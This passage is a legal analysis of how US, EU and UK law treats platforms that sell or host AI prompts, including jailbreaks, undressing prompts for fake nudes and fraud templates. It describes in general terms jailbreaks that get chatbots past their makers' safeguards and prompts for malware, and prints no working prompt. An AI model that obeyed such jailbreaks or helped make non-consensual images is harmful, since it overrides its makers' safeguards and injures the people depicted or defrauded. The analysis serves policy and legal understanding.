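The penalty is large compared with what a small marketplace earns from a prompt. A one-in-418 chance of paying it would create an expected cost of $127 per harmful listing, the level at which searching for harmful prompts became worth the expense in the earlier example. But a platform faces this penalty only after it mishandles a request, so the Act gives it a reason to answer requests promptly but little reason to search its own catalogue.

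The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the removal duty, wrote to 15 large companies before the deadline, including Reddit and Discord. It later warned 12 "nudify" sites that they seemed to offer victims no way to request removal, which suggests that it thinks the Act covers at least some sites that make images, as well as those that host them. In September it asked people to report platforms that miss the 48-hour deadline (FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026)). As of early December, it didn't seem to have sued anyone under the Act. A bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved in June, also about images, would extend removal duties to AI deepfakes that the person shown hasn't licensed, sexual or not (Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026)).

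California has targeted the companies that keep such services running. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) applies to any "deepfake pornography service", meaning a site or app whose primary purpose is to create fake sexual images of people. The law presumes that the operator knew the person shown hadn't consented, unless the operator can produce written consent. A notice telling users not to misuse the service is no defence, so a warning like the one on Civitai's bounty pages wouldn't protect a service that met the definition.

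People who knowingly facilitate the abuse, or recklessly aid it, are liable too. A victim or public prosecutor can send a supplier evidence that it is helping such a service operate. If the supplier doesn't stop within 30 days, the law presumes it is liable. An analysis for the California Legislature lists web hosts, payment processors and promoters as examples of suppliers. A victim can claim up to $50,000 without proving financial loss, or $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. Prosecutors can seek $25,000 per violation.

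A site that existed to run prompts for undressing people would meet the "primary purpose" test, but a general prompt marketplace with only a few such listings would not. A shop that sells a nudify service its standing prompt and repairs the prompt after each model update plausibly "enables the ongoing operation" of the service. That would make the law one of the few in the US under which selling a prompt could create liability. But the law exempts conduct that Section 230 protects, so a site that merely hosted another user's listing could probably still rely on that protection.

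The California law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, but no lawsuit under it seems to have become public. City attorneys are among the prosecutors who can send the 30-day notices, and San Francisco's has already shown some interest in intermediaries with the letters to Apple and Google.

Minnesota has tried to ban the technology itself, in a law that took effect on 1 August 2026. xAI sued, and Masnick's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) argues that the company has a good case. The main complaint is that the ban is too broad because it isn't limited to images made without consent. A federal judge refused to block the law before it took effect, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, so the constitutional question is still open (Masnick's *Judge To xAI* (2026)). If the law survives, a site that runs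 an undressing prompt would be an obvious target, but a site that only lists one could argue that it publishes text and supplies no technology.

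## What EU and UK law requires of a prompt platform

In the US, a site that lists jailbreaks is mostly protected by law because other people wrote them. In the EU and the UK, the same site would rely more on most jailbreak prompts being lawful. The main platform laws there deal largely with illegal content, and getting a chatbot to break its maker's rules isn't a crime in itself.

### Which prompts are illegal

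A few prompts are illegal because of what they contain. British law bans possession of manuals on sexually abusing children, so a prompt that included such advice would be illegal to keep as well as to sell. A listing can also be illegal because of its sample image.

More often, legality depends on why someone supplies the prompt. A template for polite messages from a bank is lawful on a marketing site. A seller who offers the same text as a tool for stealing passwords probably commits an offence under the UK's Fraud Act 2006. The Act makes it a crime to supply an article, including electronic data, knowing that it is designed for fraud or intending it to be used for fraud. EU countries have their own laws on helping criminals. A 2013 EU directive also requires them to punish people who intentionally supply computer programs designed mainly for hacking, but a prompt may not count as a program.

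Many jailbreaks break the model maker's terms but not the law, such as prompts that make a chatbot swear, write erotica about invented adults, or tell a nurse what dose of a drug is lethal. Those terms bind the model maker's customers, and a site that only lists text may not be a customer. General-purpose jailbreaks that leave a blank for the harmful request would mostly be lawful too, unless the seller's description revealed a criminal purpose.

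### The Digital Services Act and a site with twenty staff

Suppose a company with 20 staff and a turnover of €2 million a year runs a marketplace where Europeans buy prompts. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to the company even if it is based outside the EU. The Act's definition of illegal content includes text that is unlawful because of the activity it relates to, so the bank template can count as illegal content when a seller offers it for fraud.

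A company that runs a prompt platform isn't liable for a user's illegal prompt as long as it doesn't know about the prompt, or removes it promptly on finding out. For damages claims, it can also lose this protection if it knows facts that make the illegality obvious. Governments can't require it to monitor everything its users post, so it may publish prompts without reading them.

A company that does read its listings keeps its protection, because voluntary checks made in good faith don't forfeit it under the Act. But if a reviewer approves a listing for "fake bank texts that get past every filter", the company then knows about it, and that knowledge can end the protection. In the US, Section 230 protects a company even when it knows about the content.

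A site can also lose the exemption by promoting what its users post. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice held that eBay could lose it by helping sellers to promote their offers or improve how they were presented. In 2021 the court held that YouTube's automatic recommendations weren't enough on their own to remove the exemption. A front page ordered by votes is therefore probably safe, while a "prompt of the week" that staff choose and advertise is riskier.

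The company must give everyone an easy way to report illegal content online, and must decide on each report. A report counts as giving the company knowledge of illegal content only if a careful company could recognise the illegality without detailed legal analysis. A bank that points to a listing offering its customers' passwords has reported illegal content, but a model maker that writes "this prompt breaks our terms" has not.

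When the company removes a prompt, lowers its ranking or withholds a seller's money, it must normally tell the seller the facts and the law or site rule it relied on, whether software made the decision, and how to challenge it. This also applies to lawful jailbreaks that break the site's own rules. If Reddit told the European members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak only that the community had violated Rule 8, that was probably not enough.

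Many of the other duties don't apply to micro and small enterprises. Article 19 of the Act, reproduced in EdLaw's *Online-platform gate and protection of minors*, exempts them from nearly all of the section on online platforms, and Article 29 exempts them from the section on marketplaces.

| Duty | Does it bind the company? |
|---|---|
| Contact points for authorities and users, and a legal representative if it is based outside the EU (Articles 11–13) | Yes |
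| Clear terms that explain how it moderates, applied fairly (Article 14) | Yes |
| Notice and action, and reasons for decisions (Articles 16–17) | Yes |
| Telling the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety (Article 18) | Yes |
| Giving regulators its user numbers on request (Article 24(3)) | Yes |
| A yearly report on moderation (Article 15) | No |
| An internal complaints system, outside dispute bodies, priority for trusted reporters, and suspension of repeat offenders (Articles 20–23) | No |
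| Rules on manipulative design, advertising, recommendations and children (Articles 25–28) | No |
| Identifying professional sellers, and related marketplace duties (Articles 30–32) | No |

A small firm has fewer than 50 staff and either a turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A firm that belongs to a larger group usually has to count the group's figures too. A company that outgrows these limits has 12 months before the extra duties apply.

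Of the duties the company escapes, identifying sellers would probably be the most useful. A larger marketplace must collect a professional seller's name, address, identity document and payment details before the seller can trade there, and must make a reasonable effort to check them. That would deter people who sell jailbreaks as a business, though hobbyists might not count as professional sellers.

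The Act allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, which would be €120,000 for this company.

### Russmedia and requests for real people

European data protection law can require a site to check content before publication. SCL's *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data in user ads* (2025) describes the case that established this. In August 2018, someone posted an advert on a Romanian site owned by Russmedia, falsely claiming that a woman offered sexual services. The advert included her photos and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

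On 2 December 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled against Russmedia. Its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) requires a marketplace to identify adverts containing sensitive data before publishing them, and then to check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. Matheson's *GDPR liability of online marketplaces for user-published advertisements* explains that the hosting exemption doesn't override these duties. Russmedia therefore couldn't rely on fast removal as a defence, though it would have protected the company under the Digital Services Act.

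The ruling probably covers some of the paid requests posted on Civitai. A request that names a woman and asks for a sexual image of her contains personal data, and sensitive data includes information about someone's sex life. The Court treated the advert as sensitive even though its claim was false. But a request for a fake image doesn't claim anything about the woman's life, so a site could argue that the case is different.

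Most requests involving real people on Civitai were not explicit. A name and an ordinary photo are personal data but usually not sensitive, so the ruling's specific duty to check consent probably wouldn't apply to them. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reads the judgment more broadly, as requiring marketplaces to screen users' posts for any personal data if the marketplace uses those posts for its own commercial purposes. A bounty board whose users pay in a currency the site sells seems to meet that condition more clearly than a free forum does. Woods (2025) notes that commentators disagree about how far the judgment extends beyond its facts.

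Bird & Bird's *CJEU's Russmedia decision* questions whether small companies, and sites with many adverts, can do all this checking. A bounty board probably could, since Civitai's users posted about ten public requests a day in the period that Ghosh and colleagues studied. At five minutes each, one person could have read them all in less than an hour. Checking consent would take longer, but only a few requests would need it. Screening every image on a site of that size would be much harder.

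The ruling may not bind an American company with no European office. EU data protection law applies to such companies mainly when their data processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU, and the woman in the picture may never have used the site.

### Does the AI Act cover a prompt?

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate an output. A prompt is input to such a system, so a site that sells only prompts doesn't sell an AI system.

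A custom chatbot, which combines a prompt with a model and an interface, probably counts as an AI system under the EU's AI Act. Most of the Act's duties fall on the system's "provider", who develops it and offers it under their own name in the course of business. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Act also covers providers outside the EU. Someone who writes a free character as a hobby probably isn't a provider, but the company that runs and brands the service may be. For most chatbots, the Act requires little more than telling users that they are talking to a machine. A site that only hosts somebody else's system has few duties unless the system is in a "high-risk" category, such as software for screening job applicants.

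The Digital Services Act covers any service that stores information for its users, including prompt sites, but it has little effect when the prompt is lawful. The AI Act regulates those who make, supply and use AI systems, and mostly doesn't cover people who supply only prompts. In 2024 Gorwa and Veale wrote that model marketplaces "fall through the cracks" of both platform law and AI law. For prompt sites, this is only partly true of platform law and fits AI law better.

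The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the gap for sexual images. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned companies from marketing AI systems intended to make child abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It also bans systems not intended for this if they can predictably produce such images without significant technical modification and lack reasonable safeguards. Using a system to make the images is also banned, but the Act doesn't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so other laws have to cover a teenager who uses AI to make a nude image of a classmate.

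The new ban affects each part of the trade differently:

- **A site that runs an undressing prompt** is a clear target if it offers the service for that purpose.
- **A site that only lists the prompt** probably falls outside the ban.
- **A LoRA of someone's face** is also doubtful. The AI Act's introduction states that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.
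- **The maker of a general image model** must prevent foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that people report, including ways round its safeguards.

Pasting in a prompt is hardly a significant technical modification, so a public list of undressing prompts could be evidence that a model's maker should have expected the misuse. Model makers therefore have a legal reason to read such lists, even though the site publishing them may have no duty under the Act.

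The ban also doesn't cover images that don't show intimate parts or sexual activity, such as many bikini pictures. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Large companies face the higher of the two and small ones the lower, so our company would pay at most €140,000.

### Britain's Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers services that have a significant link to the UK and let users see what other users post. Written posts count, so the Act covers prompt platforms. Unlike the Digital Services Act, it has no general exemption for small firms, although the regulator, Ofcom, expects less of small, low-risk services.

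The Act requires a platform to assess the risk that people will use it for crime, take proportionate steps to reduce that risk, and remove illegal content promptly once it knows about it. The Act's list of priority offences includes supplying articles for fraud, so a site that sells prompts should consider fraud prompts before anyone complains about one. The original list didn't include hacking offences, so the duties are much weaker for a prompt that writes malware.

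A platform must judge a post illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that every part of an offence is present, including intent. Because intent matters, the seller's description is often better evidence than the prompt. A site would have little reason to remove the bank template if it were listed under marketing, but it would have reason to remove the same template if it were listed under "phishing".

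Ofcom said in 2024 that the Online Safety Act covers services where users create chatbots for others, such as Character.AI and Poe, and that what those chatbots write counts as user-generated content. Private conversations with a company's own chatbot were harder to bring under the Act. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reported in April that a new law would apply the rules on illegal content to AI chatbots.

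The Act allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. So far, Ofcom's most relevant cases have been about images. Under its *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025), Ofcom set out to check that pornography services verify users' ages. In November 2025 it fined the operator of a nudification site £50,000 for failing to do so, rather than for undressing people. It opened an investigation into X in January 2026 after people used Grok to undress real people in photos, and published an update that October in *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026). Ofcom doesn't seem to have acted against a prompt marketplace.

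Its newer rules also focus on images. In September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to adopt measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) followed in November with stronger rules on child abuse material. Since 29 June platforms have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid report from the person shown, much as in the US. If a company defies an order from Ofcom about such images, its managers can be prosecuted.

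Many prompt platforms are based abroad, where Ofcom has less power. Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies to stop serving a site, or internet providers to block it. Oliver Griffiths's *Online Safety Act* (2026), a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, explains that Ofcom can begin this process only while the site is breaking the rules. A fined site can therefore avoid a court order by blocking British visitors, even if it leaves the fine unpaid, and later unblock them. Griffiths suggests letting courts issue orders for unpaid fines alone, and having orders automatically extend to copies of a site.

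### British offences of supplying tools

British criminal law applies to prompts more directly than the EU's AI Act does, because several offences cover "articles" or "things", terms that include electronic data. The offences involving sexual images come from the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

| Offence | Maximum sentence | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying an article for fraud | 10 years | Since 2007 |
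| Supplying an article for hacking | 2 years | Since 2008 |
| Making or supplying a generator of fake intimate images | 3 years | Since 29 June 2026 |
| Making, possessing or supplying a generator of child abuse images | 5 years | Not by late August 2026 |
| Possessing advice on creating child abuse images | 3 years | Not by late August 2026 |
| Running or moderating an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse | 10 years | Not by late August 2026 |

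The hacking offence, in section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, covers people who supply an article intending it to be used for hacking or believing that such use is likely. Knowing that a customer might misuse a prompt isn't enough. Someone who sells strangers on a crime forum a jailbreak for writing password-stealing software would have trouble denying that they thought misuse was likely, while a researcher who shares it with a security team would not. It is less clear that the offence covers a general jailbreak, because users have permission to send a chatbot messages, so getting it to answer a forbidden question isn't obviously unauthorised access to a computer. No British court seems to have applied the offence to a prompt.

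The new offence on fake intimate images covers anything made or supplied "for creating, or facilitating the creation of" such images, including a program, a service or "information in electronic form". On a plain reading, this includes an undressing prompt and a LoRA built for fake nudes. The court asks whether a reasonable person would consider that the defendant supplied the item for that use, so a disclaimer about artistic use wouldn't protect a seller whose samples show undressed celebrities. Defendants have a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent. A seller of plain text would find this hard, since copies of the text work without any of the seller's safeguards.

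Under a separate exemption for platforms, a site doesn't commit the offence by storing a user's prompt if it didn't know what the prompt was when the user posted it and removes it quickly on finding out. The exemption applies to "internet service providers", which the law defines to include any service available over the internet. It covers storage, so it would be much less useful to a site that runs the prompt. Directors who consent to an offence by their company, or connive in it, are also guilty.

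The offence on child abuse image generators has a similar exemption, but has taken longer to bring into force. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) says the whole *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force on 29 June, but the Act's official text still marked this offence as not in force on 25 August. A later order may have brought it into force since. A government factsheet on the Act says the offence is meant for AI models optimised to make abuse images, which it described in May as not yet illegal. Making or possessing the images was already a crime.

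People who ask for the images can also commit an offence. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought offences of creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult into force on 6 February 2026. Someone in England who posts a bounty for a fake nude of an actress without her consent therefore risks prosecution, even if nobody fulfils the request. A request for an ordinary LoRA of her face would be harder to prosecute.

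### The EU, the UK and the US compared

| Law | Trigger | Duty | Largest penalty | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Knowledge of illegal content, often from a report | Remove it promptly and give reasons | 6% of turnover | Small firms, from many of the duties |
| EU data protection law, after Russmedia | An advert containing sensitive data | Check identity or consent before publishing | €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher | No exemption for small firms |
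| EU AI Act, on intimate and child abuse images | Offering a system that is meant to make them or lacks safeguards | Keep it off the market or add safeguards | €35 million or 7% of turnover | People using AI for personal purposes |
| UK Online Safety Act | Letting users see each other's posts | Assess and reduce risks; remove illegal content | £18 million or 10% of revenue, whichever is higher | Some services, such as email |
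| UK offence on fake-nude tools | Making or supplying the tool | Don't supply it; hosts must remove it once they know | 3 years in prison | Hosts that didn't know |
| US Section 230 | Helping to create the unlawful content | None for other people's content | Damages under other laws | Most sites that only host |
| US Take It Down Act | A valid request from the person shown | Remove the image within 48 hours | $53,088 per violation | Sites without user-made content |

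If the listing site ignored a report about the prompt used to defraud the bank customer in the previous section, an American court would probably still dismiss the customer's claim. In the EU, the site would lose its exemption from liability if the report made the criminal purpose clear, though the customer would still need a claim under national law. In the UK, Ofcom could fine the site for not assessing the risk of fraud, even if nobody had reported the prompt.

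If the seller had offered the same prompt as a general jailbreak, with no mention of banks or passwords, the site would probably have no duty to remove it in any of the three. Sellers can therefore avoid much of this law by describing their prompts vaguely, but customers would then find it harder to tell what they were buying.
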